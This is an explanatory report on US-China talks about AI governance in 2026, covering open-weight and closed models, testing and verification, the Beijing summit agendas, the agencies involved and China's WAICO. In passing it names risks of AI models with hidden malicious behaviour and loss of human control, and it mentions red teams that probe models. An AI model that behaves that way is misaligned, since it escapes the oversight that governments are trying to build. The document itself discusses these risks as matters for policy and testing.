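# US-China talks on AI governance in 2026: monitoring of AI models versus open access to them

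## What the two governments disagree about, and how they talked before 2026

In US-China talks on AI governance, the two governments discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence and who should make rules for it. Officials first held these talks in Geneva in May 2024. No second round followed before May 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume them. Companies in the two countries build most of the world's frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), so an international rule that either country ignored would have little effect.

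The two governments have two ongoing disagreements. The United States restricts sales to China of the advanced chips needed to train large AI models, which Chinese officials see as an attempt to hold their country back. China also wants the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance, but the United States does not.

People within both countries also disagree about how AI should be governed. Some want advanced models tested and monitored, with warnings when something goes wrong. Others give priority to open access, meaning that countries and firms should be able to obtain and use AI models without another state's permission. The two governments are not simply on opposite sides, since the Trump administration wants more American models that anyone can download and the Chinese government has called for risk testing and emergency response.

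### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. If the developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through its own service. Officials often call open-weight models "open-source", although strictly that term also covers things such as the training code.

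The leading American companies mostly sell closed models because training is expensive and they recover the cost by charging for use. Once a model's weights are public, any firm with a data centre can offer the same model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. Within weeks, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others had added it to their services, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg suspect a strategy of undercutting American developers, and they think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones, a practice called distillation.

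A developer that keeps its model's weights private also keeps control over who can use the model. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe an example in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software and that the model would not be released publicly. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards against sensitive cybersecurity and biology requests. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all public use. The government has since lifted the restriction on Fable 5. For anyone worried about misuse, the episode is a point in favour of closed models, because access could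 still be withdrawn. A bank or ministry abroad might prefer open models for the same reason.

Chinese firms mostly publish their models' weights. MacCarthy and Schonander explain this as a way to embed Chinese models in the technology people use in China and abroad. It has worked at least in part. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek as already a foundation of research and industry in many countries, and as an attractive alternative to a contract with an American provider for governments anxious about their sovereignty. But users can modify a downloaded model without its developer knowing, and so remove its built-in protections. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of such models an unsolved technical problem. They would welcome joint work on it, but they warn Washington against using safety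 talks to press China to stop publishing weights, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to weaken its industry.

### Measuring, monitoring, verifying and banning

Calls to "control" AI can mean at least four things, and a government may accept one while refusing the next.

- **Measuring** a model means testing what it can do. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines frontier models for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.
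- **Monitoring** means continuing to collect facts about models, computing power or incidents, and by itself it forbids nothing. An example is the work of intelligence agencies that track foreign frontier AI projects.
- **Verification** means checking that another party is doing what it promised. A chip that reports its location, for instance, could show whether a buyer has kept it out of a country to which the seller's government forbids export.
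- **A ban** forbids building, training or releasing a defined kind of AI system. A treaty could, for example, outlaw AI systems built for nuclear command and control.

Three of these examples come from the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gives federal agencies tasks on testing, intelligence and chip location and is reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The fourth is hypothetical. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would rather see the two countries agree on red lines, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

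The four differ greatly in how much they require of a rival. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking anybody. Verification, which sceptics criticise most, needs either the other side's cooperation or a technical way to do without it. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find nothing changed. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section of their essay containing this example.) They also expect that China would sign limits and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to them.

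This is a serious objection to a treaty that caps what AI systems may do, but a much weaker one to an exchange of testing methods, because a side that cheated would gain little. Some parts of AI are also easier to inspect than others. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe hardware as the most visible part of the supply chain, though they add that current enforcement has serious gaps. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude that talks should begin with technical experts comparing how they test models and reduce risks, without either side making concessions.

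### Official contacts, 2023 and 2024

The official talks go back to a meeting between President Joe Biden and Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to the American account (The American Presidency Project), the leaders agreed on the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese statement was vaguer, as analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted at the time, and neither government had settled the form or substance of the talks.

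Six months passed before the delegations met, on 14 May 2024, in a Geneva hotel. They talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, who also brought the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other side. His delegation included the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. (In the same month, experts from both countries with close government ties were meeting in Thailand for Track Two talks, the unofficial kind, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) recounts.)

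The two governments issued no joint statement after the Geneva meeting. Each published its own readout, a short official summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) describes an exchange on AI safety and risk management and says the United States wants to keep lines of communication open. It also records American concern over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", without specifying what misuse. The Chinese readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, calls for a leading role for the United Nations and objects to American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. Both governments described the talks as constructive. Judging by the two texts, they agreed that AI brings risks and that their leaders had been right to ask for a meeting.

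Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames the talks' meager results on mismatched delegations: the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same account. It needs some qualification, because both readouts list Chinese ministries with technical responsibilities. The difference was probably in who was in charge. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the technical agencies as supporting the diplomats, and Beijing as treating the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once treated climate talks. Better-matched experts would not have settled the dispute over chips. Singer notes that a "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington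 would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, was rejected in 2024, and he thinks it should be rejected again in 2026.

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) refers only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk. No second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about resuming the dialogue, with dealings between the two countries on AI centred on chips and computing power instead.

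Before that, Biden and Xi had agreed on one concrete statement about AI. At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Sullivan told reporters, in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), that the two countries had never made such a statement before. He did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone giving an AI control of nuclear weapons. But he worried that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries had been unable to agree on "basically anything" in the field, and he saw the statement as a place to start.

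A reporter pointed out that China had recently declined to endorse a text agreed in Seoul on keeping AI out of nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speculate about Beijing's reasons. He also had no assurance that Trump would continue the agreement.

The Lima sentence does not define human control, and it provides for no inspection or reporting, so neither government can verify that the other is keeping to it. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that each country thought the restraint wise for its own reasons and would presumably have practised it anyway. The diplomats negotiated only the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this as a good model for later understandings. It may well be one for declarations of common sense, but an announcement would not be enough to support a limit that one side wanted to break.

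### The two AI plans of July 2025

The White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. China published its own three days later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The plans differ in tone partly because they are different kinds of document. The American plan assigns tasks to named government departments. The Chinese plan is a thirteen-point appeal to the rest of the world, with no deadlines and nobody assigned to carry it out.

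The two governments are far apart on international cooperation. The Trump administration offers American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". In a section of its plan titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", it complains that too many efforts in the UN, the G20 and similar forums have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wants American diplomats to argue in these forums for rules that promote innovation and reflect American values. The plan also calls for tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and for pressure on allies to adopt them.

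The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI an international public good and the United Nations the "main channel" for governing it. It supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, and asks leading AI countries to help poorer ones with infrastructure, training and joint laboratories. The plan does not mention the United States, but its demand to "reduce and remove technology barriers" appears to refer to US export controls on chips.

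The two governments' plans nearly agree on open models, although openness is sometimes seen as the Chinese position. The White House says open-weight models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in some areas of business and research worldwide. It wants the United States to have leading open models, and start-ups and academics to have better access to computing power, but it lets developers decide whether to release their models openly. This was a change of emphasis from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked. According to Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*, that order dealt with open models mainly as part of a wider group of systems that needed testing before release if their training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A later report from a Biden-era agency was already much more favorable to open models.

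Beijing's reasons for openness have more to do with development. Its plan favours cross-border open-source communities and shared technical documentation so that more countries, especially in the Global South, can afford to build with AI. However, the plan limits the free flow of technology resources to "non-sensitive" ones and does not specify who decides what is sensitive.

Both governments also want testing. Under the American plan, CAISI works with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and examines Chinese models for censorship and hidden malicious behaviour. China's plan proposes a risk-testing system, shared information about safety threats, and platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Both governments had therefore accepted testing in principle a year before they resumed talks. Neither plan requires developers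 to submit open-weight models for testing before releasing them, and neither gives the other country a way to check anything.

### The meetings of 2026

- **13–15 May, Beijing:** Trump visits Xi, and they agree to open a government dialogue on AI.
- **20 September, New York:** economic officials discuss a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).
- **24 September, Washington:** Trump gives a state dinner for Xi during a two-day summit, which ends without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.
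- **November, Shenzhen:** the two presidents meet again.
- **Mid-December, Miami:** a further meeting is expected.

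## The Beijing summit of May 2026: an agreement to talk, and a dispute over the agenda

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit that their governments would hold talks about AI. No official statement from the summit or the days after it mentions a signed safety pact, although some news aggregators have described one.

### What each government announced

On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading for the United States, and China had so far involved Vice Finance Minister Liao Min. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, the governments planned to discuss unexpected behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks with open-source tools by non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai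 noted that sources in the Trump administration had told Reuters they wanted a channel to avoid accidental conflicts.

Bessent made the first announcement. On 14 May he told CNBC (2026), "We're going to set up a protocol", meaning an arrangement on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Diplomats sometimes call a signed agreement a protocol, which may be how the stories of a pact began. But the governments had yet to set up Bessent's protocol, and he did not mention a text. He also said the two countries could have this discussion because the United States was ahead in AI. He wanted to build "U.S. values" into AI practices and "roll those out to the world".

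Trump was less definite. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to the Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026). He said he meant "the standard guardrails", and when a reporter asked whether that covered biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he answered "Could be". In a Fox News interview that Geopolitechs reproduced, he said it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but that he wanted some.

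AI is missing from the formal summaries of the summit. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the main talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), covers trade, Taiwan, the Middle East, Ukraine and Korea. The next day's account, its *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), does not mention AI either. In the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang then listed the fields in which the presidents wanted more exchanges, from military relations to tourism, but did not include AI. On 17 May the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced new boards for trade and investment, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and Chinese farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year, but nothing on AI.

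China confirmed the talks on 19 May, after the state broadcaster CCTV asked about them at a press conference. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). He gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

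The White House issued no matching statement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal summit outcome, and takes Washington's silence as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready. This probably overstates the difference, since Beijing's announcement was a two-sentence answer to a question and Bessent had already confirmed the plan on television. AI Safety in China reported that he also counted the coming talks among the summit's three most important achievements.

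Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm this timetable. On 14 July, MacCarthy (2026) still called the dialogue "upcoming" in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*.

### Rival agendas

There was no official agenda, so think tanks and scholars proposed their own. Some Americans doubted that the governments should talk at all. Semafor reported that the debate did not divide neatly along party lines, and that some sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

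Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, would start with how to test models for extreme risks. He compares this to crash-testing cars before they go on sale, except that an AI model changes after release, as its developer updates it and users discover new abilities. Both countries' tests are still immature. Officials could compare, for example, how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Singer would not have them share techniques for getting a model to disclose sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make an attack easier.

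He has some evidence that China would be a better partner than in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, also want technical experts to start by comparing tests, but they are stricter about what to leave out. The experts would meet regularly and discuss a short list of risks:

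- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- unreliable output, such as defective code, that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure.

The experts might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. The talks would not cover export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models.

MacCarthy and Schonander think others expect too much too soon. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after the two governments had rebuilt some trust.

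They prefer what Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would take precautions for its own reasons and tell the other about them. Neither would have to verify anything, since neither country's precautions would depend on the other's. That makes the approach easy to start, but it does little about risks that come from the competition itself. A government that fears falling behind may be unwilling to delay a model for further tests unless its rival delays too. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued in September that the two governments should also discuss the pace of development.

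Chinese officials and experts suggested a wider range of topics. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). That could cover almost any safety topic. In the same interview he warned against an "iron curtain" in AI and attempts at "technological enclosure". The second phrase probably refers to American restrictions, which MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude from the agenda.

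Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the talks might cover broader topics than in 2024, possibly including AI's effect on youth employment, the Malay Mail reported. He also favors extending the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia.

Other Chinese scholars held views closer to those of the American think tanks, judging by the summaries in AI Safety in China. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, considered a sweeping framework unrealistic. She proposed exchanges on testing, rehearsals for AI emergencies and a way to communicate about incidents, because one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was willing to exchange testing methods and incident reports if the exchange was mutual. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" assessment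 rules that the United States alone had defined, and that developing countries must have a role in global governance.

Chinese analysts also disagreed about chips. Sun thought that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) instead treats chips as the most easily verified test of both governments' sincerity in the AI dialogue. During the summit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. By 25 May, Nvidia had delivered none. The Fudan researchers blame American licensing conditions as well as Chinese caution. Trump told reporters that the H200 had not come up in Beijing, then said moments later that it had.

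Even so, the exclusion of export controls is probably the easiest of the three Brookings exclusions to defend. Experts can compare red-teaming methods without agreeing on who may buy which chips, and McGuire, who wants tighter controls, sees no conflict between them and cooperation on safety. The practical danger is that Chinese delegates will raise the subject anyway, as they did in Geneva.

### Can talks about misuse leave out open models?

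The Brookings exclusion of open-source policy rules out American pressure on China to stop publishing weights, but not joint work on the security of open models. If the purpose of the talks is to keep powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists, the agenda could hardly leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Talks confined to closed models would also miss most of China's AI industry. According to The Wire China, American media reported that misuse of open-source tools was one of the summit's three AI topics, though neither government confirmed this.

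MacCarthy went further in the article he published the same day as the Brookings piece. He proposed that auditors test models before release for cyberattack abilities, help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and he would apply this to Chinese open models as well. Cloud companies and sites where developers download software and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, would have to check that a foreign open model had passed American safety certification before hosting it.

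The two articles do not strictly contradict each other. The certification would be a domestic American rule, and MacCarthy wants the dialogue to begin with only an exchange of information. But the rule would limit the spread of Chinese open models, and Beijing might well see it as the pressure that the Brookings piece warns against. Cai had already cautioned that security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange.

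Beijing may be less committed to open release than it appears. MacCarthy reports that China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users, partly because it fears the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. If so, Chinese officials would have their own reasons to discuss which models are too dangerous to publish.

The exclusion of open-source policy could probably last through a few meetings on testing methods, but it would be hard to maintain once a test showed that an unreleased model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Filters might be enough for a closed model, but for an open-weight one the safest course would be to withhold the weights. The experts would then be discussing open-source policy even though it was excluded from the agenda.

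Leaving out access to American models would only partly meet Cai's condition that the exchange be mutual. American officials can download and test Chinese open-weight models, but their Chinese counterparts cannot do the same with closed American ones. Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, but the Asia Society observes that this can easily sound like a request for sensitive technology in Washington. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, and Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States. The two sides can still compare methods without it.

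### Who would sit across the table

The Asia Society thinks mistrust is only part of the problem. It argues that in both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the authority to act on the results, while the agencies with that authority cannot do the testing. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The table lists the main bodies, based on the Asia Society's account and, for the first row, on The Decoder.

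| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the talks | Treasury | Finance ministry |
| Testing frontier models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
| Regulating AI services | No single agency | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Industry and planning | Commerce Department | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; National Development and Reform Commission |
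| Cybersecurity and intelligence | National Security Agency (NSA); Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; National Cyber Director | Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the US because it grew out of the trade negotiations that Trump had put him in charge of. The Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and his staff is small. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government and has voluntary agreements to examine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But it cannot stop a release, and its position is insecure. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

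That pause was connected with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme for models with advanced cyber abilities. It is meant to work as follows:

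1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

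Developers do not have to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearing house for companies and agencies to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the order gives the Trump administration something to bring to the talks. It may be less useful there than they hope. Because the tests are classified, American officials could describe the procedure to a Chinese delegation but not the tests. The scheme measures cyber abilities but does not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The order does not mention CAISI, the natural partner for Chinese testers, and only has the agencies consult CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

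Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went beyond the scheme and used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models. MacCarthy calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether American developers were free to decline government review.

Many Chinese ministries have a stake in AI, but none is responsible for evaluating frontier models for dangerous abilities. The Cyberspace Administration comes closest to controlling releases, since developers of large language models must pass its security assessments and register their services. However, its authority centres on online content, data and algorithms. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international AI talks but lacks the rank or technical staff to direct the other agencies.

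The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. Unlike CAISI, it does no testing itself, although several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its presence at the talks awkward.

China has an official catalogue of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency centre updated in September 2025. It covers cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, and loss of control, and it grades risks by severity. Its list is broader than the one in Trump's order, and the Asia Society considers the framework a natural reference document for technical talks.

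According to rumours, China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Communist Party's top leadership. Cai attended both presidential meetings in Beijing and has a senior role in the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration, so he could take a warning about AI directly to Xi. MacCarthy and Schonander fear that his presence would turn a technical exchange into a political one, and advise Washington to send senior officials and technical experts together. The Asia Society will be watching whether Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute on AI safety, takes part, as a sign of how seriously China takes the technical side. American officials have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even when both attended the same international meetings.

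The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to begin with risks that both governments already recognise. Cybersecurity is an obvious candidate, and the only one for which Washington has a new testing scheme, but it is among the most sensitive. Trump told reporters that when he raised Chinese cyberattacks in Beijing, Xi brought up American ones. Nuclear and biological risks may be easier to discuss, because neither government wants nuclear or biological weapons to spread. Much of the American expertise on these risks is in the Energy Department, whose laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

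## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and its appeal to developing countries

Two months after the Beijing summit, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) without the United States. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and most of its members are developing countries. Its main stated aim is to spread AI technology and skills. That makes it the closest thing the open-access side of the debate has to an institution, although its members have so far promised each other little.

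### From proposal to treaty

The Chinese government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported. Xi took the idea to the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The broadcaster CGTN presented the plan as an answer to the Global South's call to "bridge the digital and intelligent divide".

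Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) also names signatories from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, and records that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

The founders were China, ten African countries, twelve other Asian countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. No European Union member signed in July, nor did the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or most of Latin America. The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's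 *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments attended without signing.

Some signed soon afterwards. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more signatories at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

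After the agreement to establish the organisation was signed, China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and China's foreign ministry said China was the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) reported. China therefore seems to be the depositary, the government that keeps the record of who has joined a treaty. News reports in July called the organisation "established", but in November China's foreign ministry was still talking about bringing it into operation.

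### What the members have agreed to

The foreign ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, says in its summary, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), that WAICO will harmonise technical standards, help different countries' systems work together, and support an open-source ecosystem.

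*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua three days after the signing, is the fullest official account of WAICO's plans. The first priority is training and other capacity building, along with policy exchanges and joint research, so that developing countries benefit equally from AI. The second is to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and to encourage members to build open-source projects together. The third is to support the United Nations, including its Global Digital Compact of 2024.

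Sun and Zhou report that countries join as sovereign equals, stay free to cooperate with anyone else, and will not face "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. The agreement has provisions on the organisation's structure, decision-making and membership, but the official summaries do not explain how members vote, whether China has a veto, or who pays. These are large gaps for a government deciding whether to join, because an organisation in which each country has one vote and pays a fixed share of the budget would be quite different from one that China funds and staffs.

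The commitments on open models are also loose. A commitment to "encourage" open-source projects does not guarantee that any particular model's weights will be published, and the published summaries include no obligation for Chinese companies to keep releasing theirs. Safety is among WAICO's aims, but its three priorities do not include testing frontier models, reporting incidents or monitoring computing power. WAICO therefore does not currently compete with the proposals for monitoring, though common technical standards could one day include common safety tests.

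China's one quantified promise is to train people from developing countries in AI. At the conference Xi pledged 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if WAICO's other 37 members took all 1,000 places available each year, each would get about 27. That might be enough to staff a good government office, but it would not meet a country's need for engineers.

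China Economic Review calls the organisation a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system", which seems inconsistent with Beijing's demand that the UN be at the centre. Chinese officials would reply that WAICO supports the UN, and Guterres has given that argument some backing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. Still, the UN does not run it, and China will have more influence in a 38-member body in Shanghai than in the General Assembly.

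### The argument for open access

The case for open access starts with cost and does not depend on WAICO or China. A hospital that uses a closed model pays whatever the developer charges, often in a foreign currency. With an open-weight model, it still has to pay for hosting or hardware, but no single company sets the price.

Language is another reason open models appeal to developing countries. Developers train models largely on text from the internet, where English is plentiful and many African and Asian languages are scarce. A company has little commercial reason to improve its product for a language with few paying customers. If the weights are public, a university can collect text in the language, continue the model's training on it, and have native speakers test the result. This costs far less than training a new model from scratch, because the existing model already has general abilities.

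Researchers in Asia have built on both countries' models. In 2024, an institute at Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan built a Kazakh-language model on Llama, from the American company Meta. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, makes models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It had used American base models, and in November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen.

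A ministry or school system in another country that depends on a closed model also has little control over it, because the developer can raise its price, withdraw an old version or change how it answers. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He also called open source an important way to spread AI's abilities and praised China's practice, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026).

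Access can stop altogether, as the episode with Anthropic's models showed governments in June 2026. A foreign agency that had just built a service on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model within days, through no fault of its own. If the agency had downloaded an open-weight model instead, no one could have switched off its copy.

Developing countries could easily become suspicious of safety rules too, such as the American safety certification that MacCarthy proposes. If sites such as Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only if it had passed certification, a programmer in Addis Ababa might lose the easiest way to get a Chinese model, even though no Ethiopian authority had found it dangerous. The United States would have written the rule, and its companies would gain from the absence of a free competitor. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts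 an open-source path through WAICO with an American path of export controls on chips and model weights, which Beijing describes as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument if it is aimed at safety testing in general. Testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen protects Ethiopians as well as Americans, and a rule can be justified even if it benefits American companies. The argument is stronger against rules that one country writes and applies alone. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, complains that developing countries are badly underrepresented in AI governance. Letting these countries help design the tests would address much of that complaint while keeping the tests.

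### What three governments have asked for

Developing countries do not all want the same thing, and those that like open models also want things that open models cannot give them.

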